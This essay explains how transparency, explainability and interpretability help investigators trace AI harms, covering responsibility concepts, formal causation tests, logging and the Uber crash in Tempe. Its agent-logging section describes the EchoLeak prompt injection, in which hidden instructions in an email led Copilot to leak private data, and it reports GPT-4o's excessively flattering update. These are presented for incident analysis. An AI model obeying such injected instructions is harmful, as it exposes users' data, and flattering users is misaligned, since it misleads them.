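# How explainability, interpretability and transparency help trace the causes of AI harm

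## The chain from design to harm and the three properties that help trace it

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help people find out how a system contributed to a harm and whose decisions led to it. Courts, regulators, accident investigators and the companies involved may need to know this. They usually start from the harm and work backwards along a causal chain, the sequence of decisions and events that connects the system's design to the harm.

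Regulators call the event at the end of that chain an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, sets out the most widely borrowed definition in *Name it to tame it*. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters a good deal for tracing causes because it covers the many harms in which a person acted between the system and the injury. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a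 public collection of cases, also counts near misses as incidents.

### The links of the chain

In an invented case, a pharmacy puts a chat assistant on its website. A customer asks it how much of a painkiller to take, gets a figure twice the safe limit, takes that dose and ends up in hospital.

The chain begins with decisions at the developer, the organisation that builds a model or system. Its staff choose what the product is for, which data to use, which tests it has to pass and how much risk to accept.

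The next stage is training. In machine learning, engineers run a procedure instead of writing out rules for every situation. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit patterns in the training data. A language model, the kind behind chat assistants, is trained mostly on text, and its basic task is to predict what text comes next. Further training then steers the model towards answers that people find useful. The pharmacy's trouble could have started during training if the data included outdated dosage leaflets.

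Training produces the model, usually a neural network, which turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. Engineers did not write a line in it about painkillers, so they have no such line to look up.

Next, the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use (here, the pharmacy), builds software around the model. This software places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of each conversation. It may also connect the model to tools, other programs that the model's output can trigger, such as a search through a leaflet database. An AI agent is a system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal with little human direction. The fault could lie in a system prompt that permits dosing advice, or in surrounding code that fetches the leaflet for the wrong drug.

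The next link is the output or, for an agent, an action such as placing an order. The human response follows. The customer believed the figure, and perhaps a pharmacist could have checked it and did not. The injury comes last and may also have causes outside this chain; the customer might already have had a damaged liver. An investigator who finds a fault at one link still has to connect it to the next.

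### What happened, how, and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the three properties in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). In this framework, transparency shows what happened in the system, explainability shows how the system reached a decision, and interpretability shows why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

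In the pharmacy case, transparency would give an investigator the conversation, the system prompt, the model version and the name of whoever approved dosing advice. NIST defines transparency broadly, covering everything from design decisions and training data to users' choices after release, and considers it often necessary for redress. Explainability would show how the system got from the customer's question and the retrieved leaflet to the dosing figure. Interpretability would show what the figure meant. It may have been a correct maximum for patients under hospital supervision, which the customer took as advice for home use.

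Not everyone defines these terms this way. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works and "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. For Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, interpretability means that people can understand the information transparency makes available, and explainability adds an operator who gives an account to a particular audience. Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal computation.

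From here on, transparency means the availability of information about a system and how it is made and used. Explainability means that people can give an account of how the system arrived at an output. Interpretability means that people can understand how a model works and what its output means, including by studying its internal computation. NIST is revising its framework, but the changes the White House ordered in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not these definitions.

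### Why anyone needs the chain

A victim who wants compensation must know whom to claim against. A regulator or court must identify the party at fault before imposing a sanction, and clear those who were involved but not at fault. Engineers need to know the cause to prevent a repeat. These purposes require different amounts of evidence. A programmer can sometimes fix a fault without anyone settling who deserves blame, according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook.

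An inquiry into harm can stop at the wrong link in the chain. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US accident investigators documented engineering failures, including inadequate systems for reducing risk, and a poor safety culture at the company. Yet only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, accept that the driver was negligent but object that the nearest human tends to take the blame for everyone further up the chain. Other researchers have called this pattern the "liability sink" in law and the "moral crumple zone" in ethics. Porter, Ryan and colleagues see the same risk for a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI tool.

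### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". Building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses of it.

| Sense | Meaning | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one | The actor's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event |
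| Role | The actor's position carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | Duties that are clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the actor's other duties |
| Legal | The actor is liable to punishment or has to pay compensation | In negligence: a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. In most crimes: a prohibited act plus intention, recklessness or knowledge |
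| Moral | The event was the actor's own doing and, in a stronger sense, others may rightly blame the actor | A causal part in the event, a real choice and consequences that the actor could reasonably foresee. For blame, also a failure of care or respect |

The test of causation in the first row is one of several that lawyers and philosophers use. Under this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot choose to act differently. An inquiry into fault therefore cannot stop at the AI system.

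Porter and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship is on course to hit another vessel when its operator on shore loses the connection, and the ship switches to autonomous control. Heavy rain and a crust of salt have degraded the camera images too much for the obstacle classifier to handle, partly because of poor maintenance. The classifier fails to identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

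The lost connection, the dirty lenses, the classifier's failure and the design decisions behind it are all causes. The communications provider, the ship's owner, the manufacturers and the remote operator all have legal duties in the story. But the operator could not send commands once the connection dropped, so it would be hard to hold them morally responsible for what the ship did next. Whoever neglected the lenses has less of an excuse, since salt and rain are foreseeable at sea.

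Being a cause is necessary for legal liability and moral responsibility but never enough for either. Accident investigators worry that others will forget this. NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises its investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think that goes too far, and they seem right, because investigators who cannot name causes will struggle to prevent the next accident.

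### The problem of many hands

Even after distinguishing the four senses of responsibility, we still have to work out which of them apply to which people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987, and nearly 200 people died. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the ship's design was poor in several respects. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to illustrate what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

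Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996 and returned to it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues. They argue that machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task and picks the data. Another chooses the type of model, often one that a different company designed. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they selected, and yet another group watches the model after release. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose among versions. Many products also start from a model that many people at another firm have already built and trained, and put it to uses its makers never specified.

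This is why an investigator would need more than a perfect understanding of the model. Cooper and colleagues note that interpretability may help identify the people who should answer for a harm, but that identifying them also requires transparency about who did what from design to harm. They are fairly optimistic that people can meet the technical challenge of tracing harms that start in reused models.

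However, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), firms in the supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when one firm's component is combined with another's. In the pharmacy case, the model and the leaflet search might each work as promised and still produce a dangerous answer together. Investigators also cannot easily look up who supplies whom; *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on these relationships as underdeveloped.

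### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, the responsible people exist but are hard to find. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a more unsettling problem, in which nobody is responsible for the harm.

The argument starts from the premise that a person can justly be held responsible for an event only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who had control. An operator who runs the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine disrupts this division of responsibility because it changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive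 waiting for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum on average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

Matthias extends the point to neural networks. Engineers can feed them test inputs and watch the outputs, but cannot directly read what a network has stored or, more importantly, what is missing from it. The programmer changes from a coder who can explain each line into a "creator of 'software organisms'". Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

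How much of this applies to a system depends on how it learns. If a model's parameters stay fixed between updates, investigators can at least test the model that produced the harmful output. In the elevator case, that version of the model may no longer exist.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues against the premise about control. Suppose someone who knows they have epilepsy drives, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash, but most people would still hold them responsible because they knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. The same reasoning applies to someone who deploys an autonomous system. They can foresee the kind of accident, though not the particular one, and if they failed to think about it, they should have. The pharmacy could have foreseen that a language model would sometimes state a wrong dose, even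 though it could not have known that this customer would get this figure.

This seems a good reply to the claim that a lack of control always removes responsibility, but it is less convincing about whom to blame. The chapter names the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious candidate, yet Porter and colleagues expect that same person to become a liability sink. The occupant usually knows far less about how the car fails than the company that tested it, so an argument based on foresight should assign more responsibility to the company.

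The chapter also concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether a given harm falls into that gap depends partly on evidence about which failures turned up in testing, what the developer told the deployer, and whether similar incidents had already happened elsewhere. In a footnote to the elevator example, Matthias also allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

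## What counts as a cause

To assign responsibility for a harm, an investigator first needs a way to tell which events caused it. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test in tort, the branch of law in which injured people claim compensation.

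The test identifies an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event. Most science deals with types of events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general statement that smoking causes lung cancer with the statement that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year. If David would have fallen ill anyway, the second statement can be false even though the first is true. Likewise, proof that a chat assistant often misstates doses would not establish that it harmed a particular customer.

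The but-for test works well enough in the pharmacy case. If the assistant had given the correct figure, the customer would presumably have taken a safe dose and stayed out of hospital. The test runs into problems when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

### A loan refused twice

Suppose a bank refuses a loan if a credit model scores the applicant below a cut-off or if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The model uses past customers' records to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. The missed-payment rule is fixed and older than the model. One applicant scores below the cut-off because of an error in her data. She has also missed a payment in the past year, and the bank turns her down.

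The bank would still have refused her under the rule if her score had been correct, and because of her low score if her payment record had been clean. Under the but-for test, then, neither the score nor the rule caused the refusal. That can't be right, since nothing else caused it. It would also let the bank excuse either the faulty model or the rule by pointing to the other.

In Halpern's version of the puzzle, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. If the wood were so wet that the fire needed both, each would pass the but-for test. Likewise, a low score and a missed payment would each pass the test if the bank refused only applicants who had both.

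The test also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Similarly, the bank's software might check for missed payments first and refuse the application before the model runs. The model would then have had no part in the refusal, although the applicant and the outcome are the same as before. An investigator needs a record of which steps ran, and in what order, to tell the two situations apart.

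### The NESS test

Legal scholars repair the but-for test with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright later worked it out in detail. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that factor. Porter and colleagues' definition of causal responsibility uses the same idea.

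In the loan case, one such set contains the low score and the bank's policy of refusing applicants with low scores. Together they guarantee a refusal, but the policy alone does not. The missed payment and the rule form a second set that works the same way. The test therefore correctly counts both the score and the missed payment as causes.

Halpern objects that nobody has defined "sufficient". In an example that Wright discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoned tea and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because once Pamela has drunk the poisoned tea she ends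 up dead either way. If the condition does belong in the set, perhaps her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote do too, and it is hard to see where the list would end.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid the word "sufficient" by first building a causal model, which is a list of variables and a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. For the loan, let S be 1 if the score is below the cut-off, R be 1 if the rule applies and D be 1 if the bank refuses. The equation D = max(S, R) makes D equal to 1 whenever S or R is 1. In the actual case, all three are 1.

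In the 2005 version of the definition, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both really occurred.
2. (a) There is some contingency, a setting of the other variables that may differ from what happened, under which changing the factor makes the outcome disappear. (b) If the factor keeps its real value, the outcome still occurs under that contingency. This must hold even if we make only some of the contingency's changes, and even if we put any variables on the path from factor to outcome back to their real values.
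3. The factor contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

The low score meets all three conditions for being a cause of the refusal. The first holds because the low score and the refusal both occurred. Condition 2(a) holds because, if the applicant had not missed a payment (R = 0), changing S to 0 would make D equal to 0, and she would get her loan. Condition 2(b) holds because, with S at 1, D stays at 1 whether R is 0 or 1. The third condition holds because the low score is a single event with no parts to remove. The same steps with S and R swapped show that the missed payment is also a cause.

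Condition 2(b) distinguishes Suzy from Billy. It also shows why, when the bank closes the file before the model runs, the refusal is not caused by a data error that would have produced a low score. In the contingency without a missed payment, the refusal depends on that error, so 2(a) holds. But the model never actually issued a score. If we restore that step to its actual value, the bank has neither a score nor a missed payment to go on, so it would not refuse. The data error therefore fails 2(b).

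Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter. An investigator may hold other variables at their real values but may not change them. Since the applicant did miss a payment, the investigator can't suppose that she hadn't, and the low score alone no longer qualifies as a cause. The cause is now the low score and the missed payment together, and each is only "part of a cause". This has the advantage of distinguishing a bank that refuses on either ground from one that refuses only when both are present. In the second case, each factor is a cause by itself.

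Which factors count as causes can change again if the model includes more detail. Suppose the bank records whether it refused on the score alone, on the rule alone or on both. If the model has variables for all three routes, the low score and the missed payment are each full causes, even under the stricter definition. If it has a variable only for the rule-alone route, the low score is a cause and the missed payment is not even part of one. Halpern sees this as a strength, because people who disagree about causes often disagree about how to describe the situation, and writing down a model makes that disagreement explicit. In a lawsuit, though, each side's expert will have an interest in choosing variables that favor that side, so the choice of variables needs as much scrutiny as the conclusion.

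*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that Halpern and Pearl revised condition 2(b) to fit troublesome examples, without arguing that the revised condition captures what sufficiency means. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. These doubts matter little for the loan, because NESS and every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition give the faulty score a causal role. The bank therefore cannot use the rule to deny that the model contributed.

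### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these tests determine only whether a factor is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a factor that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for one that is. Here k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor alone.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. In the loan case, removing the missed payment would make the score decisive, and correcting the score would make the missed payment decisive. Only one change is needed either way, so each factor has a degree of 1/2. If the bank refused only when both factors were present, each would have a degree of 1.

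These numbers are not shares of a total, since six voters can each have a degree of 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages. They also miss some differences between the parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) considers three parties, where the third is responsible for the outcome jointly with either the first or the second. All three get 1/2, although the third belongs to both responsible pairs. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that measures how often each party changes the outcome by joining a group, when the parties join one at a time in every possible order. Here, that would give the third party 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, which seems closer to how most people would see it.

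Responsibility in this sense assumes the facts are known, while blame depends on what the person knew when acting. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

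A manager at the bank might let the model go live knowing that it would give some applicants falsely low scores. If the manager thought that half of those applicants would fail the missed-payment rule anyway, the manager's degree of blame for any one refusal would be ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or ¾. A manager who had no idea that the scores could be wrong would have a degree of blame of 0. Taken literally, this measure rewards people for not testing their systems. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what someone should have known, which they think may matter more in legal arguments. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented danger to people with high blood pressure has a high degree of blame if the calculation uses what a doctor should know, rather than the 0 that results from using what this doctor knew.

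This notion of blame is still narrower than the moral one because, by design, it leaves out the person's intentions and what else they could have done.

### When there are only statistics

The loan case is unusually clear because we know exactly how the bank decides. Often an investigator has only figures showing that people who used a system were harmed more often than people who did not. The investigator then needs the probability of necessity, which is the but-for test expressed as a probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines this as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred.

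Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same person without the system. Under two assumptions, though, it follows from the relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among non-users:

probability of necessity = (RR − 1) / RR

This is the excess-risk formula. The reasoning is that if RR is 3, one of every three users who come to harm would have come to harm anyway, and the other two would not.

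| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed per 1,000 users | 24 | 15 |
| Harmed per 1,000 similar non-users | 10 | 10 |
| Relative risk | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Probability of necessity | 58% | 33% |
| Extra victims per 100,000 users | 1,400 | 500 |

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50%. The probability that the system caused a user's harm is 58% for the first system, which meets this standard, and 33% for the second, which doesn't. Of every 100,000 people who use the second system, 1,500 are harmed instead of the expected 1,000. Nobody can tell which of the 1,500 are the 500 extra victims, and each of those victims may fail to prove their case. Of every 100,000 people who use the first system, 2,400 are harmed, and all of them could win, including the 1,000 who would have been harmed without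 it.

The probability passes 50% exactly when the relative risk passes 2, and courts have often used a relative risk of 2 as their threshold. The 1994 edition of a reference manual for US judges endorsed this threshold and defence lawyers quickly adopted it, according to Schachtman Law, a US lawyer's blog that quotes the passage. Whether they should have been able to rely on it depends on the two assumptions behind the formula.

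The first assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that no third factor affects both who uses the system and who comes to harm. If people turn to a health chatbot mostly when they are already very ill, its users will do worse than non-users even if its advice is perfect. Confounding can also hide harm. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a trial that assigned a drug at random found 16 deaths per 1,000 with it and 14 without, so the simple formula gives a probability of necessity of 12.5%. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users died and 28 per 1,000 non-users. Half the people in this second study were non-users, so their deaths came to 14 per 1,000 of everyone studied, the same as the trial's death rate without the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who avoided it, and every user who died must have died because of it. The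 probability of necessity is therefore 100%, far above the formula's 12.5%.

The second assumption, that the system never prevents the harm, is doubtful for many AI systems. A health chatbot may send one person to hospital in time and persuade another to stay at home. Suppose the second system in the table saved 400 of the 1,000 people who would otherwise have come to harm and injured 900 others. The total is still 1,500, but the system caused 900 of those injuries, or 60%. When a system can prevent harm, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability that it caused a particular injury. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) therefore stress in *The Probability of Causation* that a relative risk above 2 can establish causation, if there is no confounding, but one below 2 cannot rule it out. A defendant whose system has a relative risk of 1.5 has not shown that the system probably didn't cause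 the injury, and a developer that advertises how much harm its product prevents weakens this defence further.

Better data about the individual can narrow the range. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, an outcome occurs in 36% of exposed people and 18% of unexposed people, so the probability of causation is at least 50%. The population consists of two groups of equal size. In one group the rates are 60% and 12%, so the probability is at least 80% for anyone known to belong to it. In the other group the exposure lowers the rate, and the minimum probability falls to zero. *Causality and Association* (2007) argues on similar grounds that a single cut-off for everyone is too crude. It also reports that reforms to negligence law have let courts hold defendants liable on policy grounds even when the relative risk is below 2.

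General data on the steps between exposure and outcome can also narrow the range. In another of Dawid and colleagues' examples, such data narrow it from 60–100% to 60–76%. Because only the maximum changes, this helps the defendant and is little use to the claimant. The result assumes that nobody knows how the intermediate step went in the claimant's own case, but an AI system's logs might record this.

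### How far back causes count

None of these tests sets a sensible limit on what counts as a cause. The applicant would not have been refused without the model, the engineers who built it, the university that trained them, and so on. The consequences of the refusal also continue indefinitely. If she rents a flat because she cannot buy a house, and a year later the staircase collapses under her, the refusal counts as a cause of her injuries, but hardly anyone would expect the bank to pay her medical bills.

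In negligence, the main limit on liability is foreseeability. A careless defendant is liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. A bank can foresee that a wrongful refusal will cost someone a house purchase, but not that it will lead to an accident on a staircase. Lawyers therefore distinguish factual causation, which the but-for test and its successors address, from legal causation, which determines which factual causes count.

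People's sense of what is normal also affects what they count as a cause. In Halpern's example, a seat belt that fell short of the legal standard can count as a cause of a death, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances of the crash. The law sometimes treats another person's deliberate malicious act as an abnormal intervention that changes who counts as the cause. That could matter when someone tricks an AI system into causing harm, although a developer that had seen the same trick before would struggle to call it abnormal.

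AI can make foreseeability harder to establish. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by a senior judge and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that it is guidance and does not bind courts. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concludes that negligence claims over AI will depend on the familiar tests of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. But the consultation draft, as CMS describes it, defined AI partly by an unpredictable relationship between input and output. A developer might argue that it could not have foreseen an output that was unpredictable by definition.

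That argument is too broad. As with the driver who has epilepsy, it is enough that the developer could foresee the kind of harm. The argument is stronger when the kind of harm was new.

### The cause of the output and the cause of the harm

After an AI incident, "What caused this?" can mean "What caused the system's output?" or "Did that output cause the harm?", and people often answer one when they need the other. In the loan case, the low score and the missed payment caused the refusal, but the refusal may not have caused the applicant to lose the house, since the seller might have already accepted a higher offer. In the pharmacy case, an outdated leaflet may explain the wrong dose without showing that the customer relied on the system's answer. The customer might have already read the same figure on a forum.

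The law usually requires answers to both questions. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) sets out what claimants in Europe must prove when no legal presumption helps them. In a product liability claim, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Finding the defect may mean working out how a system's input led to its output. An expert group set up by the European Commission warned that this can be difficult, slow and expensive.

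Investigators can answer either question without answering the other. Messages and blood tests might convince a court that the dosing figure put the customer in hospital, even if nobody knows where the figure came from. Engineers might trace the figure to a single leaflet without knowing whether it harmed the customer.

Statistics can blur the difference between harm caused by using a system and harm caused by a defect in it. Dawid and colleagues point out that a but-for question has no precise answer until we specify what would have happened instead. The rates of 24 and 10 per 1,000 compare people who used a system with people who did not, so they are evidence about whether using it caused harm. They do not show that a particular defect caused harm, because even a well-designed system may carry some risk. To attribute harm to a developer's decision, investigators have to compare the system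 with the version that would have existed if the developer had decided differently. Hardly anyone will have used that version, so investigators may have to build it or infer its behaviour from records and experiments.

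## Records of what the system did and what its makers decided

Investigators almost never see a harmful decision happen, so they rely on an event log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions, to help establish what happened. They also use documents that people wrote while building and running the system, which help establish who chose the conditions that led to the decision.

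### What the log has to contain

In the pharmacy case, the conversation alone shows little more than that the assistant gave twice the safe dose. To find out where that figure came from, an investigator also needs the system prompt in force that day, the leaflet that the search returned, the exact version of the model, and the result from any program that checked the answer before the customer saw it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) therefore recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, which is the code around the model.

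Agents require more records because they act through tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record what the agent tried to do with each tool, whose login it used, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Even a good log will miss some of this. Screenshots of an agent's browser, for example, may not show that the user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

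The log should also show when a person stepped in. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without a record of the pedal, people could easily have blamed the software.

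Logs can't help an investigation if the company has already deleted them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage, unless the law required it. Short storage periods are a problem because many incidents come to light only when somebody complains. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A pharmacy customer who consults a lawyer six weeks after leaving hospital might find that the log is gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that developers extend when someone needs to investigate, and longer periods for agents doing riskier work, such as helping with financial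 decisions.

### Replaying a decision

With good records, an investigator can replay the decision by loading the same version of the model, restoring the system prompt, settings and retrieved documents, and running it again. If the wrong dose reappears, they can change one thing at a time, in effect running the but-for test as an experiment. They might take out the outdated leaflet, or put the customer's question to the model without any of the pharmacy's software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, suggests testing the model alone in this way to help insurers decide whether a fault lies with the model or with what another company built on top of it.

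Randomness can spoil an experiment that involves rerunning the system. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random picks. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both. Even with the same seed, tiny rounding differences between computers can change a close choice, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

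An investigator who can't reproduce the exact answer can still run the model many times with and without the outdated leaflet. Suppose the wrong dose appears in 30 of 1,000 runs with the leaflet and in none of 1,000 runs without it. The probability that the leaflet was necessary for the wrong answer is then close to 100% under the excess-risk formula. If the wrong dose also appears in 20 of the runs without the leaflet, the formula gives 33%, which is a minimum because the leaflet might also prevent some errors. Confounding is not a concern because the investigator decides which runs include the leaflet.

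Updates are another obstacle, because a developer can change a model without changing the product's name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI explained that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Anyone replaying an earlier conversation on the updated model would have been testing a different system. Investigators therefore need access to the old version and a log of what the developer changed and when.

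Outside data can change as well. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent may have followed instructions hidden in an outside web page, and that the page may since have changed or disappeared. The log therefore has to store the text the agent received, not just the page's address.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

A complete log of a long agent run can be enormous, so investigators need some idea of what to look for. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework based on "human factors" methods, which accident investigators use in fields such as aviation. It sorts possible causes into three types.

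System factors, such as the training data, learning method, system prompt and scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an unclear request, a tool that fails or a web page with false information. For example, a customer service agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's order.

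Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts while carrying out a task. A coding agent adding subscription payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to account for repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable flaws, without assuming that agents think like people.

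They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

| Type of factor | Possible cause of the leak | Records that would test it |
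|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or block the confidential output | Logs from the filters, documentation of the defences, and the change log for the fix |
| Contextual | A malicious email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | The email as Copilot received it, and Copilot's access permissions |
| Cognitive | Copilot failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway | The prompts at each step, the model's written reasoning, and its outputs |

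Public advisories describe the attack but leave out most of these records, so outsiders know what happened but not exactly why. The right fix depends on the cause. If Copilot mistook the email for a request from its user, Microsoft might need to mark outside text more clearly. If it recognized the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway, clearer marking would probably not help. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

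The possible causes in the table are compatible with each other. The leak would not have happened without the email, or if a filter had caught it, so the email and the failure to filter it both pass the but-for test. The framework helps investigators find causes and shows who could have removed each one, but it doesn't rank them or assign blame. It is also largely untested. Its only full worked example is EchoLeak, for which Ezell and colleagues had only public information.

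### From perception software to company oversight in Tempe

The investigation of the 2018 Uber crash shows how much investigators can learn from good records. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk, when the test car hit her at 39 mph. Uber gave investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from these records.

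| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
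| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it never identified her as someone walking across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

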